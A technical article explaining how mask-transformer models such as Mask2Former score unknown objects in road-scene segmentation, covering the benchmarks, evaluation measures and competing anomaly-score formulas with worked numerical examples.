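# Segmenting unknown road objects with mask transformers that reject all known classes

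## The task, the benchmarks and the measures

Anomaly segmentation is the computer-vision task of scoring how likely each pixel of an image is to belong to an object outside the classes in the model's training labels. Most of the research concerns road scenes, where the unknown object may be a deer or a lost tyre. Until about 2022, nearly all methods scored each pixel separately. Newer methods build on mask transformers such as Mask2Former, which first propose regions and then classify each region as a whole. These methods treat a pixel as anomalous when no region of a known class covers it, and they scored well above earlier methods on the public benchmarks. The significance of that lead depends on what the benchmarks contain and how they count errors.

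An ordinary segmentation network assigns each pixel one class from a fixed list. In driving research, the list usually comes from Cityscapes, a collection of street images from European cities with 19 evaluation classes such as road, car and person. For each pixel, the network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the 19 logits into probabilities that sum to one. The network assigns the pixel the most probable class. A deer is not on the list, but the probabilities still sum to one, so the network labels its pixels with one of the 19 classes. Training contains no examples for which every class is wrong, so the network is not trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar objects. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) includes an example of a tiger in a street scene, which a then state-of-the-art model labelled "person" with high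 confidence.

A vehicle may still brake for a tyre that its segmentation network labels "car", but if the network labels it "road", the planning software treats the lane as free. An anomaly map is a second output that marks where the class labels should not be trusted. The vehicle can avoid the marked region without knowing what is in it. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, add that the unknown objects can also become new classes in later training. It is much less clear how a planner should use the map. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, found little research on this question, and point out that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo.

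Unknown objects are usually defined semantically. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a novel colour is not an anomaly. Class boundaries can still be unclear, and benchmark designers have to set a labelling policy for cases such as whether a rickshaw counts as a car.

### Scores from a per-pixel classifier

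The simplest anomaly scores need no new training because they reuse the logits of a per-pixel classifier, a network that assigns each pixel its own distribution over the known classes. Here f_k is the logit of class k at a pixel, and p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j) is its softmax probability. The table gives the three common scores, with values for an invented three-class network. A higher score means a more anomalous pixel.

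| Score | Formula | Middle of the road, logits (10, 0, 0) | Edge between two known classes, logits (5, 5, 0) | Unknown object, logits (6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_k p_k | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Max logit | −max_k f_k | −10 | −5 | −6 |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(f_k) | −10.0 | −5.7 | −6.0 |

The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits. A pixel with logits (6, 0, 0) and one with (10, 4, 4) get the same probabilities, although the second has far more evidence for its top class. Max logit and energy both keep this overall level, and energy also lets the other classes contribute a little. Shoeb and colleagues applied simple scores to one modern network and measured average precision, which is high when unknown pixels rank above inliers. On a set of real road obstacles, max logit reached 60.2, while softmax entropy, a close relative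 of the softmax score, reached 36.9. On another obstacle set, both scored 42.7.

None of the three formulas solves the problem in the fourth column. Where a car meets the road, the network often gives both classes a middling logit, so the edge pixel gets a higher anomaly score than the unknown object. This produces a thin line of false alarms around ordinary objects. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure for max logit and energy, and finds the same problem in ambiguous background regions.

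The maps are also patchy. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) note in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation* that most such methods make a separate decision for each pixel. Neighbouring pixels share much of their input, but their scores can still differ, so half of a deer's flank can score high and the other half low. Rai and colleagues blame this pixel-by-pixel approach for noisy scores and poorly localised anomalies.

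Chan and colleagues tested a per-pixel network with a twentieth class for "something else", trained on the Cityscapes pixels that annotators had left outside the 19 classes. Its average precision was higher than that of the softmax score on their web images (36.8 against 28.0) but lower on small road obstacles (9.2 against 15.7). The leftover Cityscapes pixels are apparently a poor sample of what might lie on a road.

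### The test sets

Five sets carry most of the comparisons. SMIYC stands for SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark of Chan and colleagues.

| Test set | Test / validation images | Unknown objects | Distance from Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC anomaly track | 100 / 10 | Animals, unfamiliar vehicles and others, anywhere in the image | Far: web images from around the world |
| SMIYC obstacle track | 327 / 30 | Mostly small objects on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps | Far: other road surfaces, some night and snow |
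| Road Anomaly | 60, without a split | Animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans, construction equipment | Far: web images |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 / 100 | Small real obstacles | Near: same camera set-up, different kinds of street |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 / 30 | Cut-out animals, furniture, boats and the like, pasted in | Nearest: the backgrounds are Cityscapes images |

The anomaly track has 26 types of object, and every image shows a different scene. Its objects cover from 0.5% to 40% of the image. In the obstacle track, the average object covers 0.1% of the image. Scoring there includes only the road surface and what stands on it, so a false alarm on a building does not affect a method's score. Formally, the task in the obstacle track is to detect any object on the road, known or unknown, but Chan and colleagues chose only objects outside the Cityscapes classes, so methods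 for unknown objects can compete there. The benchmark keeps the test labels of both tracks private and scores submissions on its own server.

The benchmark's own paper gives 327 evaluation images for the obstacle track (222 new ones and 105 from earlier work), which is the right number for the standard results. These already include some night and snow scenes. The paper describes another 85 images, taken at night or in bad weather, as an extra track and leaves them out of its experiments because they differ too much from the training data. Nayal and colleagues include these 85 in their total of 412.

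*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) introduced Road Anomaly, the direct predecessor of the SMIYC anomaly track. About half of Road Anomaly's 60 images are also in the track's test set. In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) count 30, while the benchmark paper implies 32, since 68 of its 100 test images are new. Results on the two sets are therefore not independent. Road Anomaly's labels are also public, so anyone can look up older, coarser versions of the hidden labels for roughly a third of the anomaly track.

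The two Fishyscapes sets are much closer to the training data. For Lost and Found, Blum and colleagues took an existing collection of road hazards, labelled the background properly and removed sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes contains both. The camera matches the one used for Cityscapes, but the settings differ and include small residential streets, industrial areas and large parking lots. For the synthetic Fishyscapes Static, they cut objects of twelve classes, among them cow, sofa and aeroplane, out of Pascal VOC photos and pasted them into Cityscapes validation images, adding artificial fog to some. A method can score well on Static by picking up traces of the pasting, and the real images of Lost and Found serve as a check on that.

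### What the measures count

A pixel is flagged as anomalous when its anomaly score exceeds a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. The ROC curve suits this task badly because inlier pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false detections than true ones. FPR95 is the share of inlier pixels wrongly flagged at the single threshold where recall is 95%.

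AP values from different test sets are not directly comparable, because a random score gets an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels. That share is about 14% on the anomaly track and 0.3% on the obstacle track, based on the pixel counts in the benchmark paper. The softmax baseline's AP of 28.0 on the anomaly track is therefore twice the chance level, while its 15.7 on the obstacle track is about fifty times the chance level.

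AP and FPR95 can also give conflicting results. Suppose there are 1,000 anomalous pixels and 99,000 inliers. 900 of the anomalous pixels score above every inlier, and the scores of the other 100 are spread evenly among those of the inliers. Precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, which contributes 0.90 to the area under the precision-recall curve. The last 100 pixels add less than 0.01, so AP is about 90%. For FPR95, the threshold must be low enough to detect 950 anomalous pixels, including 50 of those mixed in with the inliers. Half of the inliers also score above that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%. If only 40 anomalous pixels were mixed in with the inliers, less than the 5% that FPR95 allows a detector to miss, FPR95 would be zero and AP about 96%.

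Published results can also combine a high AP with a poor FPR95. Ackermann and Sakaridis list EAM, the mask-based method of Grcić and colleagues, at AP 76.3 and FPR95 93.9 on the anomaly track when it is trained without outlier data. On Road Anomaly, they list its FPR95 as 13.4. Shoeb and colleagues report a method with AP 83.7 and FPR95 100 on a filtered version of the original Lost and Found data. Both measures pool the pixels of all images, so a few large objects can determine the scores. If the images of the anomaly track were equal in size, two missed objects that each fill 40% of their image would make up nearly 6% of all anomalous pixels, which is enough on its own to ruin FPR95.

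Pooling has the opposite effect on small objects, which hardly register. SMIYC therefore also scores components, meaning connected regions of anomalous pixels. For a true region k, let P be the union of all predicted regions that touch it, and A the pixels of all other true regions. The adjusted intersection over union is

sIoU(k) = size of (k ∩ P) / size of ((k ∪ P) without A).

Leaving out A means that one predicted patch covering two neighbouring animals does not count as an error for either. The positive predictive value (PPV) looks from the other side: it is the share of a predicted region's pixels that are truly anomalous. For a cut-off τ, a true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds τ and as missed (FN) otherwise, and a predicted region counts as a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is τ or less. Then

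F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

and component F1 is the average over τ = 0.25, 0.30, …, 0.75. The softmax baseline shows how harsh this is. At τ = 0.25 it finds 58 of the 262 true regions on the anomaly track, misses 204 and raises 681 false alarms, which gives 116 / 1,001, or 11.6%. Its average over all cut-offs is 5.9%.

Component scores need a fixed threshold on the anomaly map, and by default the benchmark uses the one that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test data itself. Shoeb and colleagues object that a deployed system has no such labels to tune on. They also object to the default filter, which discards small predicted regions (under 500 pixels on the anomaly track, under 50 on the obstacle track) and so hides scattered false alarms. Ackermann and Sakaridis criticize AP because it depends only on the ranking of pixels. On one SMIYC image, an older per-pixel method reached an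 AP of 95.5 while giving high scores to large parts of the background. Their own measure, the maximal detection margin, is the length of the longest range of thresholds over which detection quality stays above a chosen level. Few other papers report it, so AP, FPR95 and component F1 remain the usual measures.

### Outlier supervision

Many methods use outlier supervision in training. Researchers take objects from another dataset, usually the everyday photographs of COCO, paste them into driving images and fine-tune the network to give those pixels a high anomaly score. They hope that a network trained to reject pasted objects, such as a giraffe, will also reject real unknown objects, such as a mattress. In an experiment by Shoeb and colleagues with softmax entropy, this training raised AP on the obstacle track from 42.7 to 81.5 but lowered accuracy on the known classes by about two points.

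A gain of that size would exceed most differences between architectures or scoring formulas, which is one reason to rank the two groups separately. It is also unclear what the supervised results mean. Blum and colleagues argued early on that a classifier trained to tell one known dataset from another may have overfitted to the pair, and a test object that resembles a COCO object is no longer fully unknown. The extreme case is Fishyscapes Static, whose pasted test objects closely resemble pasted training objects. Supervised methods also don't benefit equally, because they use different outlier sets, and *Mask2Anomaly* (2023), the extended paper on Rai and colleagues' method, warns that performance can vary significantly with the choice. Result tables have distinguished the two groups since the first SMIYC paper, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous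 Driving* (2026) still does, with further columns for methods that retrain the segmenter or train an extra network.

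## How a mask transformer divides an image

A mask transformer proposes regions as soft masks and gives each mask a single distribution over the classes. Researchers mostly used this approach, called mask classification, to separate individual objects, such as one car from the next, until *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov, 2021) introduced MaskFormer, which used it to label every pixel with a class. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) developed MaskFormer into Mask2Former, which has become the usual base for anomaly segmentation. For example, *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) builds all its image-based baselines on Mask2Former, and *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), which introduces a dataset of laser scans, uses a related network for the same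 task in 3D.

### From the image to masks and classes

Mask2Former starts with a backbone, an ordinary image network such as the convolutional ResNet or the transformer Swin. The backbone turns the image into feature maps at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the original resolution. Coarse maps summarise large areas, and fine ones preserve outlines. A pixel decoder uses six attention layers to mix information between the three coarser maps, then merges the result with the finest map. This gives a feature vector F(x) of 256 numbers for every position x on a grid at 1/4 of the original resolution.

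The transformer decoder works with queries, which are learned vectors. Mask2Former normally has N = 100 of them, and they start out the same for every image. In each of the decoder's nine layers, a query takes in information first from the image features, only within the region its previous mask covers, and then from the other queries. After the last layer, the 100 vectors describe this particular image, and each yields two outputs.

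One output is a class distribution. A linear layer and a softmax turn query i into K + 1 probabilities: p_i(1), …, p_i(K) for the known classes, and p_i(∅) for void, the extra "no object" class. The other output is a mask. A small three-layer network turns the query into a vector e_i, and the mask value at position x is

m_i(x) = sigmoid(e_i · F(x)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A value near 1 means that the position belongs to the query's region, and a value near 0 means that it does not. The mask varies from pixel to pixel, but the class distribution does not depend on x, so one query cannot assign "person" to half of a deer's flank and "void" to the other half.

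To get a class for each pixel, Mask2Former combines the two outputs into a class score,

L_k(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) · p_i(k),

where the sum runs over all N queries. The predicted class at x is the known class with the highest score. Void takes no part in this step, because standard segmentation requires a known class at every pixel. Nayal and colleagues call L_k a logit, although it differs from the logits of a per-pixel classifier in that no term of the sum can be negative or exceed one. It is also a by-product. In the MaskFormer experiments, Cheng and colleagues tried training the network to maximise the per-pixel class likelihood directly and got poor results, so the standard loss acts on the masks and the class distributions separately.

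In *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*, Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) removed the pixel decoder and the transformer decoder and instead fed the queries into the last blocks of a large pre-trained vision transformer. Their network reached similar accuracy and ran up to four times faster. It still outputs one mask and one class distribution per query, so the same L can be computed from it.

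### Training by matching

For semantic segmentation, the training labels of an image become a set of binary masks, one for each class present. For example, one mask contains all the road pixels and another all the car pixels. With the Cityscapes classes, an image has at most 19 of these target masks for 100 queries, and nothing determines in advance which query should produce which mask.

The training therefore pairs queries with targets afresh for every image at every step. The cost of pairing query i with target j, which has class c_j and true mask g_j, is

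cost(i, j) = −p_i(c_j) + mask loss(m_i, g_j),

up to weights on the terms. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. This bipartite matching comes from an object detector, DETR, which *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced. DETR pads the list of targets with "no object" entries until it has N items. Pairing a query with a padding entry always costs the same, so the padding has no influence on which queries get the real targets.

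A matched query has to get both outputs right. Its class loss is −log p_i(c_j). Its mask loss combines binary cross-entropy, which treats each pixel as a separate yes-or-no question, with the dice loss,

dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ_x m_i(x) g_j(x) / (Σ_x m_i(x) + Σ_x g_j(x)),

which measures how well the two regions overlap. The dice term matters for small regions. If the only person in an image covers 0.1% of it, an empty mask is right at 99.9% of the pixels and has a low average cross-entropy, but its dice loss is close to the maximum of 1. For Mask2Former, Cheng and colleagues gave both mask terms a weight of 5 and the class loss a weight of 2. They compute the mask losses at 12,544 sampled points instead of at every pixel, which cut memory use from 18 to 6 gigabytes per image, and they apply the losses after every decoder layer as well as at the end.

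An unmatched query has no target mask, so it gets no mask loss, only the class loss −log p_i(∅) with a weight of 0.1. At most 19 of the 100 queries have a match, so at least 81 are unmatched in every image. The low weight keeps their void targets from overwhelming the few real ones.

Training therefore does not push an unmatched query's mask towards zero. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *iFAN* that a query can switch between matched and unmatched during training, and that an unmatched query may retain a plausible mask from an earlier stage. Several queries can then have good masks for the same object. When they checked a plain mask transformer on COCO, in 64% of cases the query that won the competition for an object did not have the best mask. This figure may not carry over to Cityscapes, because COCO models have to separate individual objects, but unmatched queries receive no mask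 loss on either dataset.

### Room to reject every known class

Adding up the class scores at one position gives

Σ_k L_k(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) · (1 − p_i(∅)),

because the known-class probabilities of query i sum to 1 − p_i(∅). In a per-pixel softmax the corresponding total is always exactly one, and with 19 classes the top class must get at least 1/19. For a mask transformer, the total can lie anywhere between 0 and N. It is close to zero when every query either has a low mask value at x or gives nearly all its probability to void. In that case no known class claims the pixel.

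The table gives an example for an invented network with two known classes, road and car, and three queries. The road query has p(road) = 0.98 and p(void) = 0.02. The car query has p(road) = 0.01, p(car) = 0.95 and p(void) = 0.04. The void query has p(road) = 0.02, p(car) = 0.03 and p(void) = 0.95.

| Pixel | Mask values (road, car, void query) | L for road | L for car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
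| Middle of the road | 0.99, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Edge between road and car | 0.50, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Unknown object, rejected | 0.03, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Unknown object, taken for a car | 0.03, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A softmax cannot express the third pixel's scores. Dividing the two scores by their sum to get a proper distribution would give 0.39 for road and 0.61 for car, and the pixel would look like an ordinary edge between the two. The overall level of the scores shows that neither class fits, and normalising removes it. Grcić and colleagues note more generally that the class scores are not distributions, and that masks that need not sum to one, together with the void class, give more opportunity to reject a pixel than a per-pixel classifier has.

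This freedom was partly a design choice. Cheng and colleagues could have applied a softmax across the queries at each pixel, so that the mask values always summed to one, but they report in the MaskFormer paper that letting the masks overlap worked better in practice. With the softmax, a pixel could avoid the known classes only by being assigned to a void query.

A per-pixel classifier can also have low logits for every class, and the max logit and energy scores rely on this. But its cross-entropy loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits, because softmax ignores that level. The mask loss does constrain it, because it trains each matched query to output 1 on the pixels of its class and 0 on all others.

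In trained networks, most mask values are close to 0 or 1. On Road Anomaly, Ackermann and Sakaridis found that more than 85% of the masks had a class, apparently including void, with a confidence of at least 0.9. Within those masks, 93% of the values were 0.1 or lower and 80% of the rest were 0.9 or higher, leaving only 1.4% in between. These figures also imply that the masks overlap a good deal. If the network had the usual 100 queries, 85 masks that each cover about 5.6% of the pixels would put the average pixel inside nearly five masks. Most of these must be surplus masks from void queries or duplicates, which fits the fact that unmatched queries receive no mask loss.

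Of the two ways to reject a pixel, void works only when the query's class is absent from the image. Suppose a boat on a trailer stands among parked cars. The query for cars matches real cars in the image, so its class distribution strongly favors "car", and this distribution applies to its whole region. Only the mask can keep the score for "car" low on the boat. In a street without trains, the query for trains can instead assign its probability to void, and then the shape of its mask hardly matters.

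In training, void marks queries that have no target in the current image, perhaps because their class is absent or because another query has taken the target. It is not a class for unknown objects, though it is easily mistaken for one. A void query's mask may coherently cover a real object, known or unknown, or it may be pure noise. Ackermann and Sakaridis could not reliably tell these two kinds of query apart by their class probabilities.

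In the Cityscapes training data, part of each image falls outside the 19 classes. A per-pixel classifier skips these pixels when it computes the loss, but under mask classification they lie outside every target mask, so the loss penalizes a matched query whose mask spreads onto them. Grcić and colleagues build their outlier supervision on this property. Even without added objects, this penalty trains a mask transformer to leave pixels unclaimed, though probably only a little, since the leftover pixels were a poor substitute for road obstacles when Chan and colleagues trained a separate class on them.

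None of this seems to reduce accuracy on the known classes, at least on Cityscapes. Cheng and colleagues compared MaskFormer with a per-pixel version that had the same backbone and transformer decoder. Both scored 78.5 in mean intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union and averaged over classes. MaskFormer scored higher only on datasets with many more classes, by 3.5 points on one with 847. Better recognition of the known classes therefore does not explain any advantage on unknown objects.

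### Evidence that queries act as one-versus-all classifiers

A one-versus-all classifier separates one class, such as "car", from everything else, so a set of 19 such classifiers can all reject the same input. Mask2Former's training is similar, because the mask loss trains a matched query to classify every pixel as inside or outside one particular class. This comparison holds only if the same query handles the same class from image to image. The matching does not require this but may encourage it, since the query whose mask is already closest to the road mask tends to get the road target, and training then moves it closer still.

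Nayal and colleagues trained a Mask2Former on Cityscapes and tested it for such specialisation on the validation images of BDD100K, a different driving dataset. They counted how often each of the 100 queries predicted each class with high confidence, for example above 98%. For every known class, one query made most of the confident predictions. The result is more convincing because the queries kept their roles on images from another source.

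A query could still dominate its class without being able to segment it alone, because queries exchange information in the decoder. Nayal and colleagues therefore returned to Cityscapes and evaluated each class k using only its dominant query. They did this in two ways:

- In hard masking, they removed all the other queries before the transformer decoder, so the remaining one had access to the image features but not to any other query.
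- In soft masking, they removed the others after the decoder, so the queries could still exchange information, but only the dominant one contributed to the prediction.

Most classes kept their IoU under both kinds of masking. Train, truck and bus lost some IoU, and soft masking did slightly better than hard masking. These three classes are rare in the training data, and their queries apparently depend on other queries. For common classes such as road and car, one query accounts for nearly all of the prediction, as expected under the one-versus-all interpretation.

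The network in this experiment had one decoder layer instead of the usual nine, so its queries had little opportunity to become dependent on each other. As Nayal and colleagues added layers, the mean IoU under hard masking fell. The queries of a standard Mask2Former are probably less independent than the main result suggests.

Ackermann and Sakaridis looked for the same behaviour in a standard Mask2Former with a large Swin backbone. On Cityscapes images, they found specialised queries, which they define as queries that predict one particular class with a probability of at least 0.9 in more than 90% of cases. This test checks only the class output, so it does not show whether such a query could segment its class on its own. They also cite the high IoU of the known classes as evidence that each mask can be read as a binary classifier, but this evidence is weaker because a per-pixel classifier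 also gets a high IoU.

Specialisation may also depend on the short class list. On datasets with 150 or more classes, Cheng and colleagues found that many MaskFormer queries covered several classes each. Some grouped similar classes, such as "house" and "building", while others combined dissimilar ones, such as "water" and "sofa". With 100 queries, some sharing is unavoidable when there are 150 classes, but 19 classes leave enough queries for each class to have its own.

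All of these tests use known classes. They show that the query for cars responds to cars and not to roads, buildings or people. It was trained to reject those, since its negative examples were the other known classes and the leftover pixels of Cityscapes. Neither the counts nor the masking experiment can show whether it would also reject a tractor, because a binary classifier can be fully independent of the other classifiers and still accept an object that was absent from its training data.

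Grcić and colleagues took the highest mask value at each pixel of the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images and plotted inliers and unknown objects separately. Nearly all inlier pixels had a high value. The pixels of unknown objects split into two groups, one with low values that were easy to separate from the inliers, and another with values as high as those of ordinary road or car pixels. A high mask value is not necessarily an error, because the mask may belong to a void query. But Ackermann and Sakaridis report that on the same dataset over half of the unknown pixels belonged to the mask of a known class, compared with over 90% of the inlier pixels. They assign each pixel to the mask with the highest value there, even if that value is low, so the share of unknown pixels with a high value in a known class's mask may be less than half.

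## Scores for pixels that no known class claims

For each query i, a mask transformer outputs mask values m_i(x) and class probabilities p_i(k) and p_i(∅), but it has no output for anomalies. In 2022 and 2023, four research groups published formulas that turn these numbers into one anomaly score per pixel. All the formulas give a high score where the known classes have little support, but they differ in how they treat support split between several masks or classes.

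Most of the scores below are negative, so a pixel scoring −0.1 is more anomalous than one scoring −0.9. AP and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the pixels, so adding a constant to the score or applying an increasing function to it changes neither measure. Some formulas that look different are therefore equivalent.

### Scores from the strongest mask

The simplest score of Grcić and colleagues depends only on the highest mask value at the pixel:

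AM(x) = −max_i m_i(x).

The name stands for "anomaly of the max-mask". AM ignores the class outputs, so a void query's mask counts as much as the road query's. AHM ("anomaly score of hard-assigned masks") ignores the mask values instead. It picks the query i* with the highest mask value at x and uses only the class confidence of that query:

AHM(x) = −max_k p_i*(k),

where k runs over the known classes. A void query gives little probability to any known class, so the pixels in its mask now get a high anomaly score. But a pixel where the road mask reaches 0.99 gets the same score as one where it reaches 0.08 and every other mask is lower still.

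### Scores from the class scores

AEM ("anomaly of ensembled mask-wide predictions") uses both outputs through the class score L_k(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) · p_i(k):

AEM(x) = −max_k L_k(x).

This is the max logit score of a per-pixel classifier, with L in place of the logits. The Mask2Anomaly score of Rai and colleagues is

1 − max_k L_k(x),

which is AEM plus one and therefore ranks all pixels identically. Ideally it is 0 on a known object and 1 on an unknown one. Rai and colleagues present it as the maximum softmax probability adapted to masks, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* still describes it that way. But the softmax here only turns each query's class outputs into probabilities. It does not normalise the class scores at a pixel, so the formula behaves like max logit, which is also the name Nayal and colleagues use when they test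 it.

RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the support for all classes instead of taking the largest. Nayal and colleagues start from the view that queries act as one-versus-all classifiers. They squash each class score into the range from 0 to 1, treat the result as the probability that the pixel belongs to that class, and subtract the total from one. Without the constant, the score is

RbA(x) = −Σ_k tanh(L_k(x)).

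The tanh function is almost the identity for small values and levels off at 1. For example, tanh(0.1) = 0.10, tanh(0.5) = 0.46, tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(2) = 0.96. A sigmoid would work badly here because L is never negative and sigmoid(0) is 0.5, so with 19 classes, a pixel with no support for any class would already have a total of 9.5. The tanh also limits the effect of duplicate masks. If two queries both assign a pixel to "road", L for road is close to 2, but it adds less than 1 to the sum.

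One minus this sum is not a true probability. The probability that a pixel belongs to at least one class equals the sum of the class probabilities only if no two classes can apply at once. Nayal and colleagues assume this, but the network does not enforce it, because masks can overlap. If a road mask and a car mask both have a value of 0.9 at some pixel and both queries give their class a probability near 1, the two tanh terms add up to about 1.42, and the "probability" of an unknown object is −0.42. The assumption also fits poorly with the idea of independent classifiers, for which the probability that all of them reject a pixel would be the product of the terms 1 − tanh(L_k). Ranking pixels by RbA requires neither mutually exclusive classes nor independent classifiers.

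### Scores from the confidence of each mask

Grcić and colleagues' preferred score, EAM ("ensemble over anomaly scores of mask-wide predictions"), first measures how sure each query is of its best known class and then adds up the results over the masks:

EAM(x) = −Σ_i m_i(x) · max_k p_i(k).

AEM and EAM differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. In AEM, one class has to be the best for the pixel as a whole. In EAM, each query can use its own best class. EAM is therefore never higher than AEM. To prove this, let c be the class with the largest class score at x. For every query, p_i(c) ≤ max_k p_i(k). Multiplying by m_i(x), which is never negative, and adding over the queries gives

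max_k L_k(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) · p_i(c) ≤ Σ_i m_i(x) · max_k p_i(k).

Negating both sides gives EAM(x) ≤ AEM(x). The two scores are equal if c is a best known class for every query with a mask value above zero. They differ most where strong masks of different classes meet.

RbA has a similar relation to EAM. Without the tanh it is minus the sum of the class scores, which can also be written as a sum over the queries:

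−Σ_k L_k(x) = −Σ_i m_i(x) · (1 − p_i(∅)).

In this form, RbA weights each mask by its total probability for known classes, while EAM weights it by the probability of the most likely known class. The two weights differ by the total probability of the other known classes, which is at most 0.1 when one class or void has a probability of at least 0.9. Ackermann and Sakaridis measured probabilities this high for most masks, so the two scores should nearly coincide on most pixels, apart from the effect of the tanh.

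The rejection score in Maskomaly, the method of Ackermann and Sakaridis, does not add up masks at all. It begins with a strict rule: a pixel is anomalous if it lies outside every mask of a known class. To soften the rule, they scale each mask by its class confidence:

reject(x) = min_i (1 − m_i(x) · max_k p_i(k)) = 1 − max_i m_i(x) · max_k p_i(k).

Here i runs only over queries whose most probable class is a known one, with a probability of at least 0.3. The score depends on the single best claim on the pixel, so duplicates have no effect. L_k includes this best claim and adds those of other queries, so it can only be larger. Together, the formulas form a chain:

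−Σ_k L_k(x) ≤ EAM(x) ≤ AEM(x) ≤ reject(x) − 1.

A formula has an advantage when it lowers the scores of known pixels more than those of unknown ones. Lowering scores everywhere does not help by itself, since only the ranking counts.

Ackermann and Sakaridis also add a border rule that caps the rejection score at 0.001 for any pixel where the mask values of two of these known-class queries both exceed 0.1. The full method combines the resulting score with an acceptance score from masks that cover unknown objects.

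### An example with two classes

The table applies all the scores to an invented network with three queries and two classes, road and car. The class probabilities, in the order (road, car, void), are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the road query, (0.01, 0.97, 0.02) for the car query and (0.02, 0.03, 0.95) for the void query. The last column includes the border rule.

| Pixel | Mask values (road, car, void query) | AM | AHM | AEM | EAM | RbA | Maskomaly rejection |
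|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.99, 0.01, 0.05 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.77 | 0.03 |
| Border between road and car | 0.50, 0.50, 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.98 or −0.97 | −0.50 | −0.98 | −0.91 | 0.001 |
| Unknown object, in no mask | 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.96 |
| Unknown object, in the void mask | 0.03, 0.04, 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.96 |
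| Unknown object, claimed as a car | 0.02, 0.95, 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.76 | 0.08 |

For the border pixel, L is 0.496 for road and 0.492 for car, each the sum of 0.49 × 1 and small contributions. AEM uses only the larger number, while RbA adds tanh(0.496) = 0.459 and tanh(0.492) = 0.455 to get 0.91. EAM adds 0.50 × 0.98 for the road query, 0.50 × 0.97 for the car query and almost nothing for the void query.

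AM fails on the object inside the void mask. It scores this object nearly the same as the middle of the road and far below the harmless border. The other scores handle the object correctly because the void query contributes little to any known class.

AHM's excellent result in the table depends on which mask is strongest. If the unclaimed object had mask values of (0.10, 0.04, 0.03), the road query would have the strongest mask, and AHM would fall from −0.03 to −0.98. The opposite error can occur on an ordinary road. If a void query's surplus mask has a value of 0.995 and the road mask has a value of 0.99, AHM marks the road as unknown. AEM, EAM and RbA hardly change in this case because the road mask keeps its full weight.

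Every score fails on the last pixel because its mask values could equally come from a real car. Any formula that uses only these values and the class probabilities must give both pixels the same score. This problem probably affects the unsupervised version of EAM on the SMIYC anomaly track. Its FPR95, the false positive rate when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, is 93.9%. Grcić and colleagues report that the rate is only 20% when the threshold catches 90%. A small share of the unknown pixels must therefore have scores as low as those of ordinary road or cars. Grcić and colleagues attribute such cases to unknown objects that resemble a known class.

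### Borders between known classes

AEM has the same problem at borders as max logit on a per-pixel classifier. In the example, it scores the border about halfway between the middle of the road and the unclaimed object. Grcić and colleagues expected EAM to help most at borders, and their example images from Fishyscapes Lost and Found show lower scores along object edges.

The shape of the function inside the sum determines how a score behaves at a border. Zeng and Tomite (2024), in *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes*, write the energy, RbA and Mask2Anomaly scores as functions of the same kind of class score, L. In the Mask2Anomaly formula, they apply an extra function to L. An increasing function such as tanh does not change the ranking there, because the largest class score stays the largest, but it does change the ranking inside a sum. The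 energy score, −log Σ_k exp(L_k), can also be treated as a sum of this kind, since it ranks pixels exactly as −Σ_k (exp(L_k) − 1) does.

The next table compares a total support of 1 for a single class with the same support split evenly between two classes.

| Score | Class scores (1, 0) | Class scores (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| AEM | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Energy, in the equivalent form | −1.72 | −1.30 |
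| RbA without the tanh | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| RbA | −0.76 | −0.92 |

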